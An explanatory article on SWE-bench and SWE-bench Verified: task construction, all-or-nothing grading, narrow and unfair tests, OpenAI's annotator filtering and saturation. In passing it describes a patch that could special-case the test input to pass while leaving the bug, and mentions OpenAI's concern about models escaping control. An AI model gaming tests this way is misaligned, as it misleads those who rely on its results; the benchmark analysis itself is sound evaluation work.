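# Human-filtered coding benchmarks and their saturation: SWE-bench Verified and its successors

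## What is a coding agent asked to do on SWE-bench, and how is it graded?

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that repair software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a more realistic test than the short programming puzzles in earlier benchmarks. In each task, the system receives a past version of a real program's code and a real report of a bug or missing feature. It must change the code to resolve the problem, and automatic tests then determine whether it succeeded.

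The best-known version is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had checked for fairness. OpenAI and the benchmark's makers released it in August 2024. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o resolved 33% of the tasks. Two years later, Steel.dev's running list of results, *swe bench verified*, showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 97%.

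The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A repository is the folder that holds a project's code and its change history. An issue is a written bug report or feature request. A patch is a file that lists which lines to remove from the code and which to add. A pull request is a proposed change that the project's maintainers discuss and then either merge into the code or reject. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program and checks the result.

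A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. On SWE-bench, it gets the repository and the text of the issue, and it must produce a patch. Jimenez and colleagues report that the median reference solution changes about 15 lines in a single function. The average issue description is 195 words long, and the average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, so much of the work is finding the right place to make the change.

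### How the tasks were made

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django, the plotting library Matplotlib and the algebra program SymPy. They used a script to keep only pull requests that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (the script looked for phrases such as "fixes #24") and that changed at least one test file. The last condition matters most for grading, because a programmer who fixes a bug and edits the tests in the same pull request has probably added a check for that bug, which the benchmark can reuse. This filtering left 11,407 candidates.

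For each candidate, the researchers then installed the project as it was just before the pull request, added and ran the new tests, applied the programmer's fix, and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They threw out projects that would not install, and candidates whose first run produced errors typical of a test that calls a function or class that does not exist yet, because anyone attempting the task would have had to guess its name.

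The filtering left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests. Django supplies 850 of them and the small web framework Flask only 11.

People did some of the work by hand, such as setting up a working installation for each version of each project. But no step had a person read an issue alongside its tests and judge whether they matched, which is why later teams filtered the tasks by hand.

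Each task is a record that includes the issue description, a pointer to the repository as it stood before the issue was fixed, the programmer's own fix (the gold patch) and the changes to the test files. The agent sees the issue description and the repository, but not the gold patch or the tests. Jimenez and colleagues also withheld the early discussion around a fix from their models, and saved it in a separate field, because it often contains hints.

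### The grading rule

To grade a patch, a script restores the repository to its old state, adds the project's new tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files that the original pull request changed. These hidden tests fall into two groups. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they show whether the agent has solved the problem in the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they show whether the agent's patch has broken something that worked before. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

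The agent resolves a task only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit. A test missing from the output counts as a failure, and so does a patch that the script cannot apply. The main score, the resolve rate, is the percentage of tasks that the agent resolves. The whole procedure now runs inside a Docker container, a sealed software environment that behaves the same on any machine. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* calls a task "unresolved" if the tests ran but did not all pass, and uses "error" for a run that produced no result.

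Grading is all-or-nothing, so a patch that passes eight tests out of nine scores the same as an empty file. This lowered the early models' scores only slightly. Jimenez and colleagues found that most failed patches did not make a single FAIL_TO_PASS test pass. Most of these changed no test result at all, and the rest broke something that had worked.

### One task from start to verdict

A bug in SymPy shows the procedure working well. When SymPy converts text such as `2*(x + y)` into algebra, it automatically multiplies out the bracket. Its function `kernS` prevents this by inserting a placeholder symbol before certain brackets while it reads the text, then removing the placeholder.

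The issue the agent receives, as OpenAI reproduces it, is titled "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment". It contains a few lines of code that call `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, followed by the resulting error message. It contains no explanation of the cause and no suggested fix.

A sensible agent would run the example to reproduce the error, search the repository for `kernS` and read the function. The mistake takes up only a few lines of the old SymPy source. The function needs a placeholder only if the text has a multiplication or minus sign directly before a bracket. In that case, it creates a name for the placeholder and stores it in the variable `kern`. The next line uses `kern` in every case. The text `(2*x)/(x-1)` has no such sign before a bracket, so `kern` is never defined and Python stops with an error.

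Later versions of the SymPy source fix this with two extra lines, which set `hit`, the variable that records whether there is a placeholder, to `False` when the text needs none. The agent's fix does not have to match these lines. The old function already sets `hit` to `False` at the top, so moving the faulty line to where it runs only after `kern` exists would be enough.

The developers' pull request added one line to SymPy's tests:

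`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

This runs the example from the issue and checks that it returns the right expression. It crashes on the old code and passes after any proper fix, so the test that contains it is a FAIL_TO_PASS test. If the agent's patch makes that test pass and the PASS_TO_PASS tests still pass, the issue counts as "resolved".

SymPy's contributor guide *Writing Tests* helps explain why the test matches the report so closely. It defines a regression test as one that would fail before a bug fix and passes after it, and notes that the example in the issue can often be used as the test. OpenAI had software developers rate the task for SWE-bench Verified on a scale from 0 (no problem) to 3, and the task got a 0 for both the clarity of its description and the fairness of its test.

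A test that is fair in that sense will not reject a good solution, but it might still accept a bad one. A patch that checked for the exact text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and returned the expected answer would pass the new line in the test while leaving the bug in place for every other input.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) opens with a subtler example from another SymPy task. In the issue, creating a point in the plane with automatic evaluation switched off fails with an error about imaginary coordinates. The coding agent CodeStory wrote a patch that passed all the hidden tests, but only the gold patch still raises the error, as it should, when a point really does have an imaginary coordinate.

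The grading also uses only the test files that the original pull request touched. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a patch can break something that only the project's other tests would reveal. So "resolved" means that a patch passed a particular set of tests, which is usually good evidence of a correct fix but does not guarantee one.

### The first scores, and what a scaffold adds

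Claude 2, the best of the 2023 models that Jimenez and colleagues tested, resolved only 1.96% of the tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%, and GPT-4 resolved none, though the researchers ran it on only a random quarter of the tasks to save money.

In these systems, a simple search program ranked the repository's files by how well their words matched the issue and pasted the top ones into the prompt. The model then had to write its patch in one go. None of these systems was an agent, because the model could not open files or run code. More than half of Claude 2's patches were too badly formed for the script to apply.

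The search was also poor. In almost half the tasks, a search limited to 27,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) found none of the files that the gold patch edits. Raising the limit to 50,000 tokens brought in more of the right files, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%, apparently because the useful lines were lost among so many others.

To separate the two problems, the researchers also gave the models exactly the files that the gold patch changes. Claude 2's score rose to 4.8%, and to 5.9% when they cut those files down to little more than the lines around the change. Bad search therefore explains only part of the low score, because Claude 2 still failed about 94% of the tasks when it was shown where to make the change.

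These models lacked a scaffold (also called a "harness"), which is software that gives a model tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits a patch. The model can therefore reproduce a bug, try a fix, see that it does not work and try another. An early example is the scaffold of *SWE-agent* (2024). Brand and Denain describe its tools: a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor with a built-in check for coding mistakes, and a search command.

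The effect can be very large. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, OpenAI found results for GPT-4 that ran from 2.7% with an early search-and-paste set-up to 28.3% with a scaffold named CodeR. Brand and Denain collected similar pairs from SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom scaffold) |
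| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (their own tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, DeepSeek's figure) |

The gaps have several causes. Some models often fail to call an unfamiliar scaffold's tools correctly, and a run that fails this way counts as a failed task. Some scaffolds have the model write several patches and then pick the most promising, which costs more and makes the model look better than it would to a user who gets a single attempt.

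Brand and Denain conclude that a score depends on the scaffold as much as on the model, which seems slightly overstated given their own results. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 10 points, while Claude 3.7 beat GPT-4o by 37 points when each used the better of its two scaffolds. Still, a score is hard to interpret without knowing the scaffold, and two scores from different scaffolds do not rank two models unless the gap is wide.

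The benchmark's maintainers have tried to avoid this problem with the "Bash Only" view of their results table, where every model uses the same minimal scaffold, a simple loop with only a command line. They warn, though, that results from versions 1 and 2 of this scaffold are not necessarily comparable. The choice of scaffold seems to matter less for the strongest recent models. Steel.dev lists Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% in Anthropic's own set-up and at 97.0% with a bash-only scaffold, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show.

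### Subsets, contamination and saturation

A score also depends on which tasks the agent was given. Besides the full set of 2,294 tasks, SWE-bench has several smaller sets, two of which are cited very often. SWE-bench Lite has 300 relatively self-contained tasks, mostly bug fixes, and is meant to make testing cheaper. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that human reviewers judged to be clearly described and fairly tested. Scores on different sets are not interchangeable. In the search-and-paste set-up, for example, Claude 2 resolved 2% of the full benchmark and 3% of Lite.

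A benchmark like this can become less useful through contamination, which is the presence of its tasks or solutions in a model's training data. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench is clearly at risk because both the benchmark and the projects it draws on are public. The dataset's description of the gold patch includes an unenforceable request, "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem". OpenAI already thought in 2024 that training data taken from the internet probably included the tasks.

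A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the top that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. A model that scores 97% on SWE-bench Verified fails 15 of the 500 tasks.

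## Why do benchmark tasks need human filtering?

The script that built SWE-bench could check that a test failed before a programmer's fix and passed after it, but not whether someone who had read only the issue would write a fix that passes the test. For some tasks almost nobody would, because the test depends on a conversation that the agent never sees.

A GitHub issue usually starts a discussion. A user reports unexpected behavior, a maintainer asks for details, and they may disagree about whether it is a bug at all. Someone proposes a change, and reviewers ask for revisions. The opening message can be vague without doing much harm, since anyone confused by it can ask. The tests in the finished pull request check the change that the group settled on. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that descriptions, code and tests do not always match because a project's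 tests were written to validate one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. SWE-bench uses the opening message as the task description and the tests to grade solutions, but withholds most of the discussion and revision in between.

### Three faults

OpenAI named three problems with the benchmark in 2024: unfair tests, underspecified issues and unreliable environments.

Some tests, usually called narrow tests, are so specific that they reject a correct solution for differing from the original in a detail the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. Other tests, called wide tests, are partly or wholly unrelated to the issue because they check behaviour the issue doesn't cover. This can happen when a pull request makes several changes and the issue describes only one.

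An issue is underspecified if it leaves open what a correct solution must do. This fault often occurs with a narrow test, and which of the two to blame can be a matter of taste. For example, a test that requires a particular error message is fair only if the issue mentions that message.

In a faulty environment, tests fail whatever the patch contains. Old code needs old versions of the packages it relies on, which are hard to reassemble years later. Jimenez and colleagues used one installation per release because creating a separate one for every task would have taken too much manual work. In May 2024, a user reported on SWE-bench's issue list that tasks from the astronomy library Astropy would not install.

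SWE-bench's maintainers, with support from OpenAI, moved the benchmark to Docker containers in June 2024, which helped but did not fully solve the problem. The research group Epoch AI points out that the instructions for building the containers generally do not fix package versions, so containers built at different times may differ, and a build fails if a package is no longer available. To avoid this, Epoch AI published ready-made containers for 2,290 of the 2,294 tasks. Its own SWE-bench Verified results in 2026 still cover only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it had validated on its machines.

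Finding a broken environment doesn't require judging the issue. If the gold patch fails its own tests, something is wrong with the set-up or the tests. A narrow test is harder to find because the gold patch always passes it.

### A test that demands an exact sentence

OpenAI uses the task scikit-learn-14520 as its example of an unfair test. Scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning, and its `TfidfVectorizer` turns documents into numbers based on the words they contain. A user noticed that one of its functions accepts a setting called `copy` but always behaves as if it were `False`. The user reported this in an issue a few lines long, which links to the code and ends with "Is there anything I am missing?"

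When a setting has no effect on the function it is meant to control, an agent must first decide whether this is a bug or intended behaviour. If it is a bug, the obvious repair is to make the function obey the setting, but the agent could also remove the setting.

The developers instead left `copy` in place, still without effect, and added a warning for anyone who uses it. The hidden test calls the function with `copy=True` and passes only if Python issues a `DeprecationWarning`, the standard notice that a feature is due to be removed. The warning must contain the words "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a second sentence stating that support will end in version 0.24.

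The issue doesn't mention a warning. The developers settled on the wording while discussing the pull request, which the agent cannot read. An agent that made `copy` work would therefore fail, as would one that guessed the developers' plan and wrote "The copy parameter is deprecated". The agent might infer the version numbers from other warnings in the repository, but neither it nor a human engineer with the same information could match the sentence without extraordinary luck, unless the agent had seen the pull request in training.

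The original filter was meant to catch tests that call functions not yet written. It missed this task because the scikit-learn test calls only existing code. On the old version, the test runs normally and fails because no warning appears, as a good test for a missing feature would. The arbitrary choice is in a piece of text, which the filter did not check.

### What broken tasks do to a score

Suppose that a share *b* of the tasks is broken. An agent passes a share *p* of the fair tasks and a share *q* of the broken ones. Its score is then

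score = (1 − *b*)*p* + *bq*

If the broken tasks are impossible, *q* is zero and the score is (1 − *b*)*p*. An agent that solves 60% of fair tasks scores 42% on a benchmark where 30% of the tasks are impossible. The table gives the score for other combinations.

| Pass rate on fair tasks | No impossible tasks | 10% impossible | 30% impossible | 50% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
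| 60% | 60% | 54% | 42% | 30% |
| 80% | 80% | 72% | 56% | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

The bottom row shows the apparent ceiling, which is the highest score a perfect agent could reach. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, scores will level off near 70%, and someone unaware of the faults may conclude that agents have stopped improving. Impossible tasks also shrink the differences between scores, so a real gain from 60% to 80% on the solvable tasks appears as 14 points instead of 20.

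Broken tasks distort a weak agent's score only slightly in absolute terms. If 30% of the original tasks had been impossible, Claude 2's score of 1.96% would still have meant a pass rate of only 2.8% on the rest. Broken tasks became a serious measurement problem once agents could solve a substantial share of the valid ones.

The share *q* is not always zero, though. In their paper on the Agentless scaffold, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) read all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, removed 51 that they considered unreasonable (*b* = 17%), and recalculated the scores of existing systems on the other 249. CodeStory's agent, then at the top of the table, rose from 43.0% to 45.8%. It had resolved 114 of the 249 remaining tasks (*p* = 46%) and 15 of the 51 removed tasks (*q* = 29%).

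SWE-agent running on GPT-4 instead fell from 18.0% to 16.9%. It had resolved 12 of the removed tasks, a higher rate than on the rest. With so few tasks, that could be chance, but it may also be because Xia and colleagues removed both unfairly hard tasks and the 4.3% of Lite tasks whose issue contains the exact gold patch. A flawed benchmark can overstate or understate an agent's ability, depending on its mix of flaws. OpenAI judged that the original SWE-bench mostly understated it.

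### Why an underestimate worried OpenAI

OpenAI used the benchmark to judge whether its models were becoming dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would track catastrophic risks in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and "model autonomy". OpenAI worried that an autonomous model might acquire resources, improve itself, or copy itself out of the company's control.

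Each category had four levels. A model reached Medium autonomy if, for example, it could carry out well-specified coding tasks in a small or specially made repository with only basic scaffolding. It reached High if it could do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a real production codebase, where that work would be a significant step towards a model improving itself. The company could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was High or lower.

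A benchmark score that is too low usually hurts the model's developer, but here a low score was reassuring, so a benchmark full of impossible tasks could make a capable model look safe. The framework also committed OpenAI to forecasting risks so that it had time to prepare, and a score is a poor basis for a forecast when impossible tasks cap it at an unknown level.

Wrongly rating a model Low instead of Medium probably had modest immediate consequences, because OpenAI could still have released the model under either rating. SWE-bench was also only part of the evidence. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated Low, the autonomy tests included tasks such as loading a language model onto a rented cloud server. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) lists SWE-bench Verified as one of four autonomy evaluations, and the company rated o1 Low as well, although the model resolved about 41% of the tasks. An underestimate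 would have been more dangerous as models approached High, because OpenAI could then have released a model that its own rules prohibited. OpenAI has since revised the framework and replaced the original scorecard with Capabilities Reports.

### SWE-bench Lite and the limits of automatic rules

The benchmark's makers had already produced SWE-bench Lite without having anyone review the tasks individually. They wanted to cut costs and to encourage people building their first systems, since the very low early scores on the full benchmark might have intimidated them.

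SWE-bench's website lists the rules for Lite. They exclude a task if:

- the issue has fewer than 40 words, or contains an image, an external link, or a reference to a particular commit (a saved change), pull request or other issue
- the gold patch edits more than one file, creates or removes a file, or has more than three separate blocks of changes
- the tests check an error message

SWE-bench Lite is a sample of 300 of the tasks that remained after filtering. Most of the filters select for small, self-contained problems, and the resulting set is easier. In early August 2024, the best agents scored 43% on Lite and 20% on the full benchmark.

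Only the rule on error messages deals directly with unfair tests. The other rules remove some bad tasks by accident, along with good ones. For example, the length rule cannot distinguish a short, clear bug report from a short, confusing one. It would exclude the scikit-learn issue, which is 36 words long as OpenAI prints it, even if each link counts as a word. It would also exclude the SymPy issue about `kernS`, which is clear but has only about 30 words.

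The rule on error messages is also crude, because checking an error message is fair if the issue quotes it. The rule misses other tests that require a name or output format the issue doesn't state. Whether a test is fair depends on what the issue says, so someone has to read the two together.

When Xia and colleagues examined SWE-bench Lite, they found that 10.0% of its issues lacked information needed for a solution. Some of these tasks required a function name or an error message that the issue did not give, and they note that Lite's filtering was supposed to have removed such cases. Other issues suggested two solutions, only one of which would pass the tests. A further 5.0% of issues proposed a fix that differed from the developers' eventual fix, so an agent that followed the user's advice could fail.

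*Agentless* came out in July 2024, a month before SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI cites it as concurrent work. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults.

Language models can now do some of this reading. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a much larger collection of tasks, filtered by three AI models with a prompt adapted from the instructions for SWE-bench Verified's human reviewers. A task stays in only if all three models judge the issue clear enough to implement. This step assesses the issue text, so it would not by itself expose a test that contradicts a clear description. *SWE-rebench V2* partly covers this gap with an automatically generated list of the functions and classes that the tests use, with a short description of each. An agent that receives the list doesn't have to guess the names, so tasks that a stricter filter would discard become usable.

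### Does filtering remove the vagueness of real work?

A reasonable objection to filtering is that software engineers often get vague requests, and working out what the person wants is part of the job. Brand and Denain accept that the filtering was necessary, but argue that it leaves a "somewhat biased subset" of real coding, in which the issue is clear and the solution well defined. They add that some of the discarded issues might have been solvable with more context. Agents do seem to find vague requests difficult. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes them as still "brittle" when instructions are underspecified, which leads to wasted computation or failure.

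Some vagueness is fair. A competent engineer can often settle an open question by looking at how nearby code handles the same thing, and a filter that rejects every imprecise issue will lose tasks that test this skill. The scikit-learn task is different because the answer isn't in the repository. An engineer could sensibly ask the maintainers what they want, but an agent in SWE-bench has nobody to ask. Keeping such a task would penalise an agent for a reasonable guess and would be a poor measure of how well it handles unclear requests.

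Researchers can test that skill by making clear tasks vague on purpose. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) runs each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in three ways. The agent gets the full issue in the first and only a summary with details missing in the second. In the third, it gets the summary but can question a second AI model, which plays the user and has the full issue and the locations of the files that need changing. The researchers can then measure how much worse an agent does when details are missing and how much it recovers by asking questions. The comparison works only if the full version of each task is fair, since otherwise an agent could ask all the right questions and still fail.

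## How were the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified chosen?

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to review a random sample of 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each task separately. A task stayed in only if none of the three found a serious fault, which left about 539 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them. Nobody reviewed the 595 tasks outside the sample, so their absence from SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean they are faulty.

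The developers were not necessarily experts in the 12 projects. To train them, OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully enough to be confident of the answers, and built an entrance test from them. Every candidate received detailed feedback and had to pass the test. Those who passed, whom OpenAI calls annotators, then had time to get to know each codebase before judging its tasks.

Each of the 1,699 tasks received three reviews, for a total of 5,097. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the labelling took about 2,265 hours of engineers' time, or 80 minutes per task and about 27 minutes per review.

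### What the annotators had to judge

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* contain the full form. Annotators first familiarised themselves with the original pull request and the relevant code. They then read the issue description and imagined being an experienced engineer who had to resolve the issue with full access to the codebase but was "not able to ask for clarification". OpenAI told them to ignore external links and the discussion below the issue, because the agent would see neither.

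In the second part they studied the gold patch and the new tests, and judged whether every reasonable solution would pass. Both judgements used a scale from 0 to 3, which reads roughly as follows:

| Label | Issue description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | Every possible correct solution passes |
| 1 | There are gaps, but one sensible reading | Most correct solutions pass, though some unusual ones may fail |
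| 2 | The issue is vague, and it is unclear what would count as success | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | The issue is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check something else |

OpenAI treated scores of 0 and 1 as minor and removed tasks with a 2 or 3. A task's removal can therefore depend on whether a solution that fails its tests is "unusual" or "perfectly reasonable", and two competent programmers can easily disagree about that. The scikit-learn task whose test requires an exact deprecation warning is a much clearer case, and the form itself uses it as an example of a 2 for the description and a 3 for the tests.

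OpenAI told annotators in the form that the most common problems were tests "relying on a new function, variable name, or error message" that appeared in the gold patch but not in the issue. Annotators had to justify each label in at least 100 characters and cite specific files, functions or lines where relevant.

In the last part of the form, annotators rated difficulty by estimating how long an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours with the codebase would need to understand the problem and write the fix. The choices were less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. If the issue was hopelessly vague, annotators were to assume that someone had since explained what was wanted. The estimate therefore leaves out the time spent working out an unclear request, which can be a large part of an engineer's job.

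Finally, annotators could describe any other major fault in their own words, and they rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5. OpenAI's published rule for removing tasks doesn't use these ratings, so an objection counted the same however confident the annotator was.

The form's question about tests covered only whether they might fail correct solutions, not whether they might pass wrong ones. An annotator who noticed a weak test could report it as another major fault, but the form had no instruction to look for weak tests. SWE-bench's website describes the annotators as ensuring that "the test patches are correct", which is more than this question could establish. The question also didn't cover the PASS_TO_PASS tests, although an unfair one can fail a good patch just as easily.

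### One objection removes a task

To combine the three reviews, OpenAI took the most severe label on each criterion. If two annotators gave a task's tests a 0 and the third gave them a 2, the task counted as a 2 and was removed. OpenAI also removed any task in which even one annotator reported another major fault. It chose this rule because problems are easy to overlook. It accepted that the rule would also remove good tasks, and described the filtering as probably "overzealous".

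Annotators objected to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. These and other faults eliminated 68.3% of the sample. Since the first two figures sum to 99.4%, at least 31% of the tasks must have drawn both objections. This overlap is expected because vague issues and narrow tests tend to occur together. Only 7.2% of the tasks were removed without any objection to the tests.

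OpenAI published the individual labels, so other researchers could check how often the annotators agreed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) sorts them into those on which all three annotators took the same side and those on which they did not. Its counts, together with OpenAI's percentages, give approximately this picture:

| | All three accepted it | They disagreed | All three objected |
|---|---|---|---|
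| Issue description | 1,049 | 589 | 61 |
| Tests | 660 | 718 | 321 |

All three annotators objected to fewer than one in ten of the roughly 650 descriptions that drew any objection. For tests that drew an objection, the figure was about three in ten. If OpenAI had removed a task only when all three annotators objected to the same part of it, more than 1,300 tasks would have remained, before removing any with other major faults. The number of tasks removed therefore depended at least as much on the removal rule as on the quality of the tasks.

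*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a similar benchmark in seven other programming languages, settled disagreements differently. It followed OpenAI's guidelines but used two annotators per task, who reviewed each other's answers and agreed on a final label. It kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, or 66%, compared with 32% for OpenAI's filter. This method cannot explain the whole gap, because the tasks came from different projects and the questionnaire was different too. But annotators who discuss their answers can withdraw objections based on a misreading, which OpenAI's annotators had no chance to do.

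OpenAI used the difficulty estimates only in the last step. It had about 539 tasks left and wanted 500, so it kept as many as it could of those estimated to take over an hour and chose the rest at random. Because it dropped so few tasks, this preference could hardly change the mix of difficulties. SWE-bench Verified has 45 of these harder tasks, or 9.0%. If none of them were dropped, they made up 8.3% before this step.

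### An illustrative calculation

How good does an annotator have to be for this rule to work? The following numbers are invented, apart from the share of tasks that survived. Suppose that half of all tasks are flawed, and that each annotator misses a flaw 40% of the time, independently of the others. A flawed task survives only if all three miss its flaw, and the chance of that is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

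Since half of the tasks are flawed, the flawed tasks that survive make up 3.2% of the original sample. Only 31.7% of the sample survives, so flawed tasks make up 3.2 / 31.7, or about 10%, of what remains. A set of 500 would contain about 50 flawed tasks, even though the rule removed nearly 94% of the flawed tasks in the original sample.

When annotators wrongly object to a sound task, they remove it and so raise the proportion of flawed tasks among those that survive. If they never did this, the whole sound half would survive and the flawed share would be only 3.2 / 53.2, or 6%. But the actual survival rate was 31.7%, so the annotators in this example must have thrown out 43% of the sound tasks as well, which means that each of them wrongly objected to about 17%.

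With the same error rates, other rules would have given these results:

| Rule | Flawed tasks that survive | Sound tasks that survive | Tasks left out of 1,699 | Flawed share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 40% | 83% | 1,044 | 33% |
| Three annotators, majority decides | 35% | 92% | 1,083 | 28% |
| Three annotators, any objection removes | 6.4% | 57% | 539 | 10% |
| Six annotators, any objection removes | 0.4% | 32% | 279 | 1% |

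A majority vote would have been barely better than a single annotator, because when each person misses 40% of flaws, at least two of the three will quite often miss the same one. On these assumptions, OpenAI was right to reject a task on one annotator's objection. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI's vice-president of research Mia Glaese defended the cost of three reviews per task and added that "maybe we should have done more". In this example, six reviews per task would have left a much cleaner set, but fewer than 400 tasks would have survived even if OpenAI had reviewed all 2,294.

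All of this depends on the word "independently". Suppose instead that a fifth of the flawed tasks have a kind of flaw that no annotator would notice, and that each annotator misses a quarter of the others. Each still misses 40% of flaws overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), so nobody would look any less reliable than before. But the share of flawed tasks that survives is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 0.21,

which is more than three times as high. If 31.7% of the sample survives as before, a third of the final set is flawed. Extra annotators hardly help, because six of them would still let through the fifth that nobody notices. In the extreme case, where all three annotators miss exactly the same 40% of flaws, the second and third catch nothing new and 63% of the final set is flawed.

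### How far did the annotators agree?

Oliva and colleagues measured the agreement in OpenAI's labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. They first reduced each label to acceptable (0 or 1) or not (2 or 3). Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the descriptions (0.21 in another passage of the paper). By convention, labels with an alpha below about 0.67 are too inconsistent to rely on.

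For comparison, the invented annotators above would reach an alpha of about 0.19, so their error rates are not absurd for judging descriptions, though they look too pessimistic for judging tests. But alpha cannot rule out mistakes the annotators share, since three people who overlook the same fault count as agreeing.

Careless work by OpenAI's annotators is probably not the main reason for the low figures. Oliva and colleagues tried the procedure themselves on 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym, with seven software engineering researchers and two reviews per task. They spent a week beforehand studying OpenAI's labels and met at least weekly to discuss disagreements. Over seven weeks and about 882 hours, their agreement never reached the threshold either, and in one of those weeks their agreement on tests was slightly below chance.

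Familiarity with a project seemed to help the team agree. They agreed most about tests in the first week, when many tasks came from Pydantic, a data-checking library they had already discussed in depth. They agreed least in a week of tasks from SQLGlot, which they knew much less well. They concluded that labelling on this scale is impractical without people who actively contribute to each project. OpenAI's annotators had much the same problem, since the codebases they worked on were often new to them.

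*SWE-rebench V2* compares OpenAI's labels with those of several AI models that used the same rubric, counting a description as bad if any one of the three annotators had objected to it. GPT-5.2 flagged only 18% of these bad descriptions, but a human had also objected to 80% of the descriptions it flagged. The model may be too lenient, or many of the objections may have been one person's opinion, which another reader had no particular reason to share. The second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the result, since all three annotators objected to only 61 descriptions.

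### What the annotators could not easily see

The disagreements mostly led OpenAI to discard sound tasks. Faults that all three annotators overlooked are more serious, because the faulty tasks were kept. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two researchers reread the labels and removed 148 of the roughly 660 sets of tests that all three annotators had accepted, mostly because the tests require an exact error message that the issue does not contain. If all 148 sets were unfair, this fault alone would affect 22% of the accepted sets, about twice the rate for all faults combined in the example with independent errors.

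That count is probably too high, though. One of the paper's own examples is a Django task about commands that crash with a long error trace when a user mistypes an argument. The test checks for a line ending in "invalid int value: 'twelve'", which does not appear in the issue. But `argparse`, the standard Python tool that Django uses to read command-line arguments, generates that wording. A programmer who made the requested fix would produce it without knowing it in advance, so the annotators had good reason to accept the test.

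Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two AI models each task's issue and tests, without the gold patch, and asked whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that fails the tests. They first tried this on tasks that OpenAI had excluded because all three annotators had faulted the tests but found the issue clear. Both models objected to 65 of the 67 such tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had held back for the final trial. Both models also objected to 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They raised few objections to tasks that both annotators and agents had handled without trouble, so it is unlikely that most of the 117 are false alarms.

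At least one surviving task has the fault that the form warned about. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. The issue is a request for diagrams that take account of type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a developer who solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail before the tests started. None of the three annotators gave this task a label of 2 or 3.

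The three trained developers may have missed this partly because of the order in which they worked. They opened the pull request before reading the issue, and then had to judge the issue as if they did not know the answer. Someone who has just seen `get_annotation` in the solution can easily forget that an agent would have to invent that name. AI judges seem to have a similar weakness. In *SWE-rebench V2*, adding the gold patch and the tests to the prompt cut the share of bad descriptions that the judge caught from 24% to 10%. This is only an analogy, and people may be better at setting aside what they know, but it is a reason to have someone judge the issue before seeing the fix.

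The annotators also worked mainly by reading. OpenAI asked them to study the tests carefully, but not to run them or write a solution of their own. To find a narrow test this way, an annotator has to think of a different correct solution and work out whether it would pass. An existing second solution makes this much easier, because it either passes the test or fails on a particular line, and the annotator can then check whether the issue justifies that line.

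In the summer of 2024, even the best agents still failed most of the benchmark, so most failed patches were simply wrong and would have revealed little about the tests. Olivia Watkins, a researcher at OpenAI, told Latent Space that faults are much easier to find by looking at "a very smart agent's best effort solution" than in the abstract. When OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified again in 2026, it assigned at least six engineers to each task and concentrated on tasks that a much stronger model had repeatedly failed.

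## What did the filtering change?

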